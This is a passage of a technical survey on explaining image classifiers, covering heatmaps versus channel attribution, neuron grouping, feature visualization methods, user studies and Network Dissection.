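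The most serious complaint is that a heatmap adds up the contributions of all the detectors at each position. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* illustrates this with a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. The heatmaps for a young child, a young adult and a person over 60 all highlight the eyes, but the channels behind them responded to large irises and round eyes in the child, more visible whites and eyebrows in the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs in the older person. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) raises the same problem for the choice between classes. If several logits are sensitive to the same area, a map of that area can't explain why one was highest.

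### Semantic dictionaries and channel attribution

An explanation of what a network detected needs a readable way to refer to the network's neurons. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they remarked that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even experts. Their solution, the semantic dictionary, pairs each neuron's activation with a synthesized image of what excites that neuron, and sorts the pairs by activation, strongest first. For the labrador's head, the reader sees a row of small pictures that look like a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur.

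"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures rather than words to show what neurons detect, because a word can lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other detectors may respond to things that have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

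A semantic dictionary shows what the network detected, without showing whether it affected the answer. For that the article uses attribution. Let A_pk be the activation of channel *k* at position *p*, and S_c the logit of class *c*. The estimated contribution of that cell is its activation times its gradient:

r_pk = A_pk · ∂S_c / ∂A_pk.

If the ear detector has an activation of 2 at some position, and each extra unit of activation there raises the logit by 1.5, its contribution is 3. This calculation is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. It compares each activation with zero, which is a more sensible reference point for neurons than for pixels. A pixel value of zero usually means black, whereas a zero from a neuron with a ReLU means that the neuron did not detect its feature.

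The contributions form a block of the same shape as the activations, and there are two obvious ways to summarize it. Spatial attribution sums the contributions across channels at each position, Σ_k r_pk, and gives a heatmap. Channel attribution sums them across positions for each channel, Σ_p r_pk, and gives a list of detectors with their scores. Grad-CAM comes close to channel attribution, but loses the breakdown by channel when it adds its weighted channels together.

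### The same heatmap from different evidence

Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, one for ears and one for fur. The table gives the contributions to the "labrador" logit in four images.

| Image | Position 1: ear, fur | Position 2: ear, fur | Heatmap: position 1, position 2 | Channel totals: ear, fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| B | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
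| C | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| D | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

Images A and B have the same heatmap, but the network classified A mainly by an ear and B mainly by fur. The channel totals show this difference.

Channel totals also lose information, because they leave out position. A and C have the same totals, 3 for ear and 1 for fur, but the ear response is at position 1 in A and at position 2 in C. If position 2 is a cushion in the background, the ear channel responded to a cushion, and only the heatmap gives a hint of this.

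Showing both summaries helps but isn't always enough. A and D have the same summaries, although in D the ear detector contributed at both positions and the fur detector contributed at position 1 instead of position 2. Contributions can also be negative, so a position where an ear adds 3 and something else subtracts 3 has the same total as a position where nothing contributed. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both summaries "extremely lossy". In its interactive diagrams, pointing at a channel shows a heatmap of where that channel was active, which recovers much of the missing detail for one channel at a time.

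### Regions as a replacement for pixels

A defender of heatmaps can answer the complaint about single pixels by scoring regions instead. XRAI, a method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, cuts the picture into overlapping segments at six scales, computes Integrated Gradients from a black and a white baseline, and then repeatedly selects the segment with the highest score per unit of area. On a photograph of two goldfinches, the highest-scoring 3% of the picture covered one bird and the highest-scoring 10% covered both.

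A region's total score can be more reliable than the scores of its individual pixels. In the two-pixel example, completeness requires the two pixel scores to add up to the score at the peak minus the score at the baseline. This difference is at least 0.5, however unfairly Integrated Gradients splits it between the pixels. In a larger picture, completeness fixes only the total over all the pixels, so it doesn't guarantee the reliability that Kapishnikov and colleagues observed in regions. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the pixel scores for "cat" were both positive and negative on each animal, but they added up to a positive number in the box around the cat and a negative number in the box around the dog.

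*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain a network's judgements about which parts of a phone screen look tappable. It warns that XRAI's regions may leave out important details that pixel methods show.

Pixels depend on their neighbours, which is a reason to use larger units, such as regions. But regions can't separate detectors that respond to the same place. If we merge the two positions in the table into one region, all four images get a score of 4.

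### What the argument takes on trust

Explaining with neurons still requires attribution. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* examined four channels that all responded to buttons and keys. When the network classified a remote control, two channels for round buttons received positive scores, a channel for keyboard layouts received a negative score, and the fourth received none, although it was active. For a laptop, the pattern was almost the reverse. A list of active neurons would have suggested that all four supported both answers.

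More recent methods also use attribution to choose neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for instance, ranks the neurons of a hidden layer with Integrated Gradients before describing the top ones in words. It therefore needs a baseline for the neurons, as a pixel map needs one for the pixels.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They thought no existing attribution method was quite right, and they worried about path-dependence, where the credit depends on the order in which the inputs change. Suppose a logit equals the ear activation multiplied by the fur activation, and both rise from 0 to 1. If the ear activation rises first, the logit stays at 0 until the fur activation rises, so fur gets all the credit. In the opposite order, ear gets it all. Integrated Gradients raises both together and gives each a credit of one half.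 Activation times gradient gives each a credit of 1, for a total of 2, though the logit is 1.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" responds that the problem is smaller when attribution covers fewer layers, because the calculation from one layer to the next is nearly linear. It also reports from experience, without giving measurements, that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from the input. Part of this argument has mathematical support, since activation times gradient is exact for a layer followed only by averaging and a weighted sum that produces the logits. But that result doesn't apply to mixed4d, the layer in the article's opening example, because three more blocks of layers come after it.

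They also doubted whether a neuron means the same thing in every image. If the "ear" channel in the table also responded to car wheels, an ear score of 3 might have nothing to do with ears. The article reports that many of GoogLeNet's neurons seem to represent meaningful ideas, but that some respond to a mixture, such as cats and cars. The article used GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so the demonstrations show the approach at its best.

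The article argues that a feature can be useful without being a flawless detector. That is reasonable for exploring a network, but less reassuring for explaining a particular decision, where a single misfire can make the explanation wrong. Leavitt and Morcos, who criticized both kinds of method, warn that intuitions based on individual examples can be illusory.

Olah still held the main view in 2024, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that a saliency map may show what was important to a model but doesn't reveal the algorithm the model runs. He also said that lots of the about 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, have no obvious meaning, and that the right unit is sometimes a combination of neurons.

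### Too many neurons to read

A saliency map is a single picture, whereas a hidden layer of GoogLeNet has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of cells. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that a person would need hours to understand the many channels that each affect the output slightly. It calls for explanations on a "human scale", but also says that looking at individual cells, its own remedy for summaries that lose information, makes the problem of scale far worse.

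Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much a reader can take in with 125 online workers. Some saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", and marked which were present. Each concept added to or subtracted from the scores of four possible classes, and the workers then guessed which class the model had chosen.

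With 8 concepts, the workers recognized 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per photograph. With 32, they recognized 56.8% and took 46 seconds. The extra concepts didn't improve predictions. Choosing the class that scored highest on the workers' own marks matched the model's answer 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. Workers who saw only example photographs of each class matched it 60.0% of the time, and took less time. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and could see how much accuracy they would lose with each choice, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64.

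These concepts were words from a labelled dataset, and marking them one by one takes more work than glancing at a ranked list of pictures. But if people struggle with 32 familiar words, they are unlikely to manage several hundred synthetic images.

An explanation can deal with this by showing only the neurons that matter most. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, ran GoogLeNet on all the photographs of a class, counted how often each channel was among the most active, and drew a diagram of the frequent ones and their strongest connections. The diagram summarizes the whole class, so the reader doesn't have to compare explanations of many images. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) explains one prediction at a time. It looks for a minimal set of neurons that is enough to preserve the prediction, then draws a heatmap for that set.

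### Grouping the neurons

Olah and colleagues chose to group neurons. Many channels rise and fall together, so a reader loses little by treating them as one. The article flattens a layer's activations into a table *A*, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates it with two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of *W* gives the amount of each channel in one group, and the matching column of *U* gives how strongly that group is present at each position. Non-negative matrix factorization adjusts both matrices to minimize the total squared error.

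If two ear detectors have activations of 2 and 4 at one position, and 1 and 2 at another, the second is always twice as active as the first. A single group with the recipe (1, 2) and strengths of 2 and 1 therefore reproduces all four numbers exactly. If the last activation were 3 instead of 2, one group could only approximate the numbers, and the explanation would omit the difference. A realistic layer of 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels has 98,000 activations. Six groups describe it with six heatmaps and six recipes, and each recipe can be shown as one synthesized picture. This restores both the "what" and the "where", but omits whatever the groups don't capture.

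The table being factorized determines what the groups leave out. Groups made from activations describe what the network detected, those made from gradients describe what would change its answer, and those made from attributions describe what produced its present answer. The article's diagrams use activations. Because squared error gives little weight to small numbers, these groups can omit a weak activation that has a large effect on the logit.

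The groups also belong to a single image, and the article says that reusing them on another would not work well. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by factorizing the activations of many image crops from one predicted class. The resulting groups, called concepts, can then be reused on a new photograph, with a strength calculated for each. The paper's first example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap failed to explain the mistake. CRAFT showed that the two concepts with the most influence on the classification were dirt and what looked like ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

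Since a group that makes sense to people may still be irrelevant to the network, Fel and colleagues estimate its importance separately. They multiply the strength of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and record the output *Y*. The importance of concept *i* is

S_i = E[Var(Y | M_others)] / Var(Y),

where M_others are the random multipliers of all the other concepts. This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, if only concept *i* can vary. For an output of 2M₁ + M₂, the first concept has an importance of 4/5 and the second 1/5. Unlike a gradient, the measure covers large changes, including removing a concept completely.

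CRAFT's concepts have no names, so a reader has to work out what each one is from example crops. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) criticizes this and argues that such methods also tend to highlight coarse regions. Its own method ties each concept to a phrase such as "pointy ears" and draws a heatmap for it. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) keeps explanations short by showing the three most important concepts, each with a location and a score. For an ambulance, the top concept was on the chevron-style markings.

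### Whether people do better with "what" and "where"

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on three tasks in which people studied a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new images. In the husky-versus-wolf task, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time by the third session, compared with 84.1% for Grad-CAM and 62.9% for no explanation. Averaged over the three sessions, their accuracy was 1.53 times that of people without explanations. The ratio was only 1.38 for people who saw the concepts but not the heatmaps showing where they occurred, so the locations seem to have helped.

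On a second task, classifying fossil leaves, CRAFT and the best heatmaps scored nearly the same, 1.15 and 1.13. On the third, telling kit foxes from red foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87, worse than no explanation, and none of the heatmap methods beat no explanation either. These results support adding concepts to heatmaps in some tasks, but they are little evidence about single neurons, since CRAFT's concepts are groups of neurons.

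*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* reports a user study that tested explanations based on individual channels. The researchers trained one network to rely on a black border around the picture and another that didn't, then asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. Participants who saw a heatmap and example images for each relevant channel recognized the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 50% on either measure. The participants knew which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't establish that they would have found an unfamiliar one.

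People who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77%. The channel explanations led to the most correct answers but got the lowest ratings for clarity, possibly because they gave people much more to look at.

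## Finding what makes a neuron fire

A ranked list of channels explains a prediction only to a reader who knows what each channel responds to. To find this out, researchers usually either search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate a neuron most, or compute a new picture that activates it even more strongly. The computed pictures are more striking, but in direct comparisons they haven't helped people predict a neuron's responses any better than the photographs have.

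### Photographs from the top and the middle

To find a neuron's top images, a researcher runs the network on every picture in a dataset, sorts the pictures by the neuron's activation, and keeps perhaps the first nine. A channel has a grid of activations, one per position, so the researcher must reduce each grid to a single number, and the method affects the ranking. On a grid of 100 positions, a response of 50 at one position and 0 elsewhere averages 0.5, while a response of 1 everywhere averages 1. Ranking by the average therefore favours a faint texture that fills the frame over a small object that produces a strong response, and ranking by the maximum does the opposite.

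The top images for a neuron don't show which part of their content activates it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear along with dogs' faces. Nine photographs of dogs therefore can't show whether the neuron detects eyes or faces. The channel that Zeiler and Fergus traced to background grass is a real case of this problem. Top images show a correlation within one dataset, and a different dataset might give a different impression of the neuron.

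Nine photographs also show very little of a neuron's behaviour, since ImageNet's training set has 1.3 million. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the worry that the most strongly activating images miss features that drive a neuron to only 70% of its maximum. If a channel reaches 10 on dog faces and 7 on car wheels, and the dataset has plenty of dogs, all nine top images will show dogs. Someone who then sees the channel reach 7 on a photograph of a van will wrongly conclude that the network detected something like a dog's face.

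The remedy is to sample photographs from the neuron's whole range of activation, for example by drawing a few at random from each tenth of the scale between zero and the maximum. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes being able to do this as a big advantage of photographs, because a computed picture generally shows only an extreme. Photographs from the middle of the range are also useful for testing a verbal description of the neuron. If "dog face" is right, photographs that produce half the maximum activation should contain something close to a dog's face, such as a small or partly hidden one.

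### Climbing towards a stronger activation

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Feucht and Bau write the objective that Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009 as

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for the picture x, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, it might be possible to raise the activation forever just by increasing the contrast.

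For the toy neuron with weights −1.22, −0.03 and 3.05, the answer is easy to calculate. With ρ = 1, the best input is a scaled copy of the weights, (−0.37, −0.01, 0.93), and the activation is about 3.29. A neuron deep in a network has no such formula, so the software starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is a small step size. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The target can be one cell, the whole channel, a logit, or even an entire layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used whole channels and ran 2,560 steps per picture.

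On its own, this process produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why the patterns form, but they trace part of the problem to layers that skip or pool positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which synthesizes pictures for combinations of neurons, reports that the plain method still often produces such patterns, and uses the 2017 recipe to suppress them.

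### Keeping the picture legible

One way to suppress the patterns is to subtract a penalty and maximize

a(x) − λR(x),

where R measures some way in which the picture differs from a photograph and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the picture after each step has a similar effect. Both methods remove noise, but they also discourage sharp edges, which real photographs contain and many neurons respond to.

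Another remedy is to shift, resize and rotate the picture slightly at random before each step. A fine pattern that excites the neuron only in one exact alignment then does little to raise its activation, while an ear still excites an ear detector after moving a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

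The same recipe adjusts waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform writes any picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, so the recipe scales the waves to make broad changes easier than fine ones. This changes the route of the climb, but not the set of possible pictures or the activation each one produces. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the results looked much better. They couldn't tell whether the change only speeds up the climb or also leads to a different peak.

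A stronger constraint is to train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among its outputs. The pictures then look like photographs, but it may be unclear whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator. All these methods involve a compromise, because weak constraints may allow patterns that no photograph has, while strong ones may introduce things that merely accompany what the neuron detects. The main reason to synthesize a picture is to separate what the neuron detects from those accompanying things.

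### Several pictures for one neuron

Even a clear picture can suggest too narrow a description of what a neuron responds to. For one GoogLeNet channel, a single optimized picture showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several different pictures, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. They revised the description to dog fur. The photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, though one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

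They got different pictures by optimizing several at once and rewarding dissimilarity. For each picture they calculate a table

G_ij = Σ_p A_pi · A_pj,

where A_pi is the activation of channel *i* at position *p*. An entry is large if two channels are active in the same places, so the table describes the picture's textures and ignores where they are. The diversity term is

C = −Σ_{m≠n} cos(G_m, G_n),

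where the cosine is 1 for two pictures whose tables have the same proportions. Maximizing C along with the activations pushes the pictures apart. For a channel that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball. The pressure to differ can also put irrelevant things into a picture, including eyes, so a detail that appears in only one of the pictures is weak evidence.

Simple patterns need several pictures too. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate this with the complex cells of the visual cortex, which respond to stripes in a particular direction wherever the light and dark bars fall. A standard model of such a cell adds the squares of two striped filters that are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the stripes shift by an angle φ, the filters give cos φ and sin φ, and

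cos² φ + sin² φ = 1

for every φ. Gradient ascent would end with the stripes in one position, which depends on the starting noise. A reader with only that picture could easily think that the position mattered.

### Magnitude constraints for deeper networks

The 2017 recipe works well on GoogLeNet but not on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to synthesize a picture for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer. On average, the pictures contained far more fine detail than real photographs. The researchers had not seen this in older networks such as VGG.

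Their method, MACO, makes the excess impossible. Each wave in a picture has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and adjusts only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. The choice relies on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty, and it uses only two random changes at each step, a crop and some added noise.

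Fel and colleagues showed 500 synthesized pictures to six other classifiers and counted how often the classifiers chose the intended class. For pictures synthesized from the transformer FlexiViT, the classifiers chose the intended class for 64% to 96% of MACO's pictures and 25% to 61% of those made with the 2017 method. This is evidence that MACO's pictures contain features that other networks share, but it can't show whether the pictures reveal what is specific to FlexiViT.

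A legible picture can fall far short of the true maximum. In a further experiment, removing random crops and noise raised the average logit of MACO's pictures for FlexiViT from about 5 to 11.7, but made the pictures less natural on both of Fel and colleagues' measures. The picture a reader sees is therefore the best one under rules that people chose, and different rules could give a different picture for the same neuron.

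### What a maximum leaves out

Even if the optimizer found the picture with the highest possible activation, that picture could be unlike anything the neuron normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example by the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise. The "optimal" image for this neuron may be a plain grey square, although the images that excite it in practice look like television static.

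The grey square follows from the way probability works with many pixels. Let each of the 150,528 values in a picture vary independently around mid-grey in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If x_i is a value's distance from mid-grey, the probability density of a whole picture is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ_i x_i²),

which is highest when every x_i is zero. If the neuron's activation rises with this density, its optimum is the grey square. But the sum of squares for an actual sample of noise is close to 150,528, so the sample lies at a distance of about 388 from the grey square, and almost every sample lies within 2 of that distance. The most probable single picture is one that the noise will practically never produce.

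The usual remedies wouldn't help with such a neuron. A total-variation penalty is zero for a grey square, so adding it makes the wrong answer even more likely. MACO can produce neither the square nor the static, because both have Fourier magnitudes very different from an average photograph's. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that revealing a spurious feature may require a picture with an unnatural spectrum.

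Huszár's neuron is imaginary, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Don't trust your eyes*. They assume that someone knows which inputs activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, and wants to predict its response to another input. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range between them. For neural networks in general, no way of using these two inputs guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer about which extreme the new activation is closer to.

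Two very simple neurons illustrate the problem. Each has two inputs between 0 and 1:

- f(x₁, x₂) = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂
- g(x₁, x₂) = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂

The functions f and g both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so perfect feature visualizations of them would be identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. The optimal picture shows everything that raises the activation, but not how much each part matters.

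The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case. Neurons in trained networks may be more predictable, and researchers rarely rely on only two pictures. Photographs that activate a neuron moderately provide information that the theorem does not cover.

### Tests with people

Borowski and colleagues measured how well the pictures help people predict what activates a channel. In their first experiment, ten people saw nine reference images that strongly activated a given GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it very little. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to choose the one that would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

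Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with pictures made by the 2017 method. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they did little better than guessing.

A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed that photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did. With the full set of references, participants chose correctly 91% of the time using photographs and 72% using synthetic images. With only one strongly activating image, the figures were 73% and about 65%. Experts did no better than other participants. Choosing channels that seemed especially easy to interpret made no significant difference either, which counts against the suspicion that researchers publish only flattering examples. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised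 when participants chose correctly, because they couldn't see what in the images indicated the answer.

Photographs had an advantage in this test, since the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that explanations are mainly meant for natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's response range, where the task is easiest. A participant could also match the general scene without knowing which feature caused the response.

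Zimmermann and colleagues made that strategy much harder to use. Their participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square hidden. One square was placed where it reduced the channel's activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The researchers recruited 323 online workers and analysed the responses of 50 in each of five groups, which differed only in their reference images.

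People who saw synthesized pictures chose correctly about 67% of the time. Results were almost the same with photographs or a mixture of the two, while people with no references were correct 60% of the time. Much of that 60% probably came from common sense, because always choosing the copy with the main object visible would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers.

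This gives little support to the claim that synthesized pictures isolate causes better than photographs do. But it doesn't show that synthesized pictures are misleading, because the task itself may have limited every group's scores. One group saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, which nearly gives away the answer, and still scored no higher. The hidden square covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224 picture, so it often removes several features at once. Participants also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

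Fel and colleagues tested MACO in a similar way with 174 people, using logits of three networks instead of hidden channels. People made significantly more correct choices with MACO's pictures than with pictures from the 2017 recipe, which were not significantly better than no pictures. The transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. No group was given photographs as references, so the results don't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

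### Inside the network, photographs and synthesized pictures differ

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a way to check feature visualizations without relying on human judgement. They first showed that a network's owner can fake them. They added a few components to GoogLeNet that made its visualizations show whatever they wanted while hardly changing its accuracy on photographs. Such tampering may be rare, but it proves that a neuron can respond one way to photographs and another way to the pictures an optimizer produces.

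They then tested for this difference in an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a synthesized "cat" picture explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on the way to the logit as a photograph of a cat. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two pictures, and put the result on a scale:

s = (ρ_synth − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff).

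Here ρ_synth measures the similarity between a photograph and a synthesized picture of the same class, ρ_same between two photographs of one class, and ρ_diff between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when the synthesized picture resembles a photograph of its class as much as another photograph of that class would, and 0 when it resembles that photograph no more than a photograph of a different class would.

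The scores were close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Differences in colour and texture might explain the low scores in the early layers, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that scores should be higher in layers that represent object parts and complex concepts. They conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

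That conclusion is somewhat too strong for the evidence. The experiment covers only final-layer neurons in one network, with pictures made by one method. The correlation also includes every activation in a layer, many of which may not affect the logit. A picture full of cat faces with no background could differ from a photograph in most of its activations and still raise the "cat" logit through the same few detectors. Borowski and colleagues' participants were also right 82% of the time, so they must have learned something true about hidden channels. But the result does mean that anyone who treats a synthesized picture as showing a neuron's normal behaviour needs to provide evidence that it does.

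Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise combining it with photographs that strongly activate the neuron, although tampering can affect these too, and running their check on new versions of the method. The 2017 article already included the caveat that feature visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. For more reliable pictures, Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks with a more predictable structure or moving away from maximizing activation.

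*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that MACO still produces repetitive patterns on modern networks. It takes the second route, adjusting a picture until its activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For each channel in a few layers, VITAL sorts the activations across positions, sorts those of the reference photographs, and penalizes the squared differences. If a channel has activations of 0, 1 and 5 in the references, a picture that repeats the same ear everywhere might have 5, 5 and 5. The differences are 5, 4 and 0, so the penalty is large even though repetition raises the average activation.

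In tests that included a user study, Görgün and colleagues found VITAL's pictures easier to understand than those of earlier methods, although it still had trouble with complex arrangements of objects. For a hidden neuron, VITAL uses the image patches that activate it most as references. Correlation is again a problem here, because patches that excite a beak detector may also contain grass. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation, so the picture is only as trustworthy as that attribution.

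## Putting a neuron's function into words

Someone still has to look at a channel's top photographs and synthesized pictures and decide what they have in common. This is slow for a layer with hundreds of channels, and two people may describe the same channel differently. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the description. The earliest method, probably still the best known, compares each channel with a fixed list of words.

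### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel as a detector for one kind of thing in a picture, and measured how well it marked out that thing. They needed pictures with known contents, so they merged five existing datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, Broden has masks showing exactly which pixels contain them, while textures and scenes are labelled for the whole picture. A pixel can belong to several masks, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

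The method has four steps for each channel *k*:

1. Run the network on every picture and collect the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the picture and mark the pixels where the activation reaches T_k. The marked pixels form the channel's own mask, M_k.
4. Compare M_k with the mask L_c of each concept *c*, using a measure of overlap called intersection over union (IoU):

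IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|.

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both counts cover the whole dataset, except for images that have no labels of the concept's type. The channel's label is the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the channel a detector for the concept.

Suppose a channel's mask covers 200 pixels, a concept's mask covers 300, and they share 100. The union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. This is high for the method. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) singles out bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25 as especially good.

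A selective neuron can still have a low IoU. If a neuron fires on 50 pixels of a dog's ear, inside a dog mask of 1,000 pixels, its IoU for "dog" is 50/1,000, or 0.05, even though it never fires outside the dog. It only just qualifies as a dog detector, and if it fired on 30 pixels, it wouldn't qualify. "Dog ear" would be a much better label. If the ears covered 60 pixels, the IoU would be 50/60, or 0.83, but the method can only find this label if someone has drawn masks for dog ears. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues describe a neuron that detects the legs of wooden stools, which would score badly on "chair". They also note that Broden lacks some concepts, such as the corner of a room.

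The threshold affects the labels too. Since a channel's mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, its IoU for a concept that fills 20% of them can't be much above 0.005/0.2, or 0.025, even if the two match as well as possible. A looser threshold would allow higher scores for large concepts, but it would also change the labels. Zhou and colleagues describe one channel that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses, and with a loose threshold the best label for both was the colour brown. The strict threshold was therefore a deliberate choice to find what is specific about each neuron, even though it ignores most of the neuron's activations.

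### What the labels showed, by layer and by network

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against descriptions that people had written for the channels of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Online workers saw 15 pictures with a channel's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The table counts the channels for which people had already agreed on a valid description, grouped by the type of concept described.

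| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels people could describe | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Workers accepted the human description | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
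| Workers accepted the automatic label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Objects outnumbered colours and textures from the third layer on, which fits the progression from simple to complex patterns that Zeiler and Fergus saw. The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures were often a bad fit. Even in the last convolutional layer, the automatic labels were clearly worse than the human descriptions. Some disagreements were about how to interpret a pattern. People described one channel as "horizontal lines" where the automatic label was "crosswalk", and another as "windows" where it was "chequered".

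To compare networks, Zhou and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, possibly because recognizing a scene involves recognizing many objects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours networks with many channels, and VGG came first when they divided by the number of channels. Tripling the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 channels to 768 produced many more detectors, but increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

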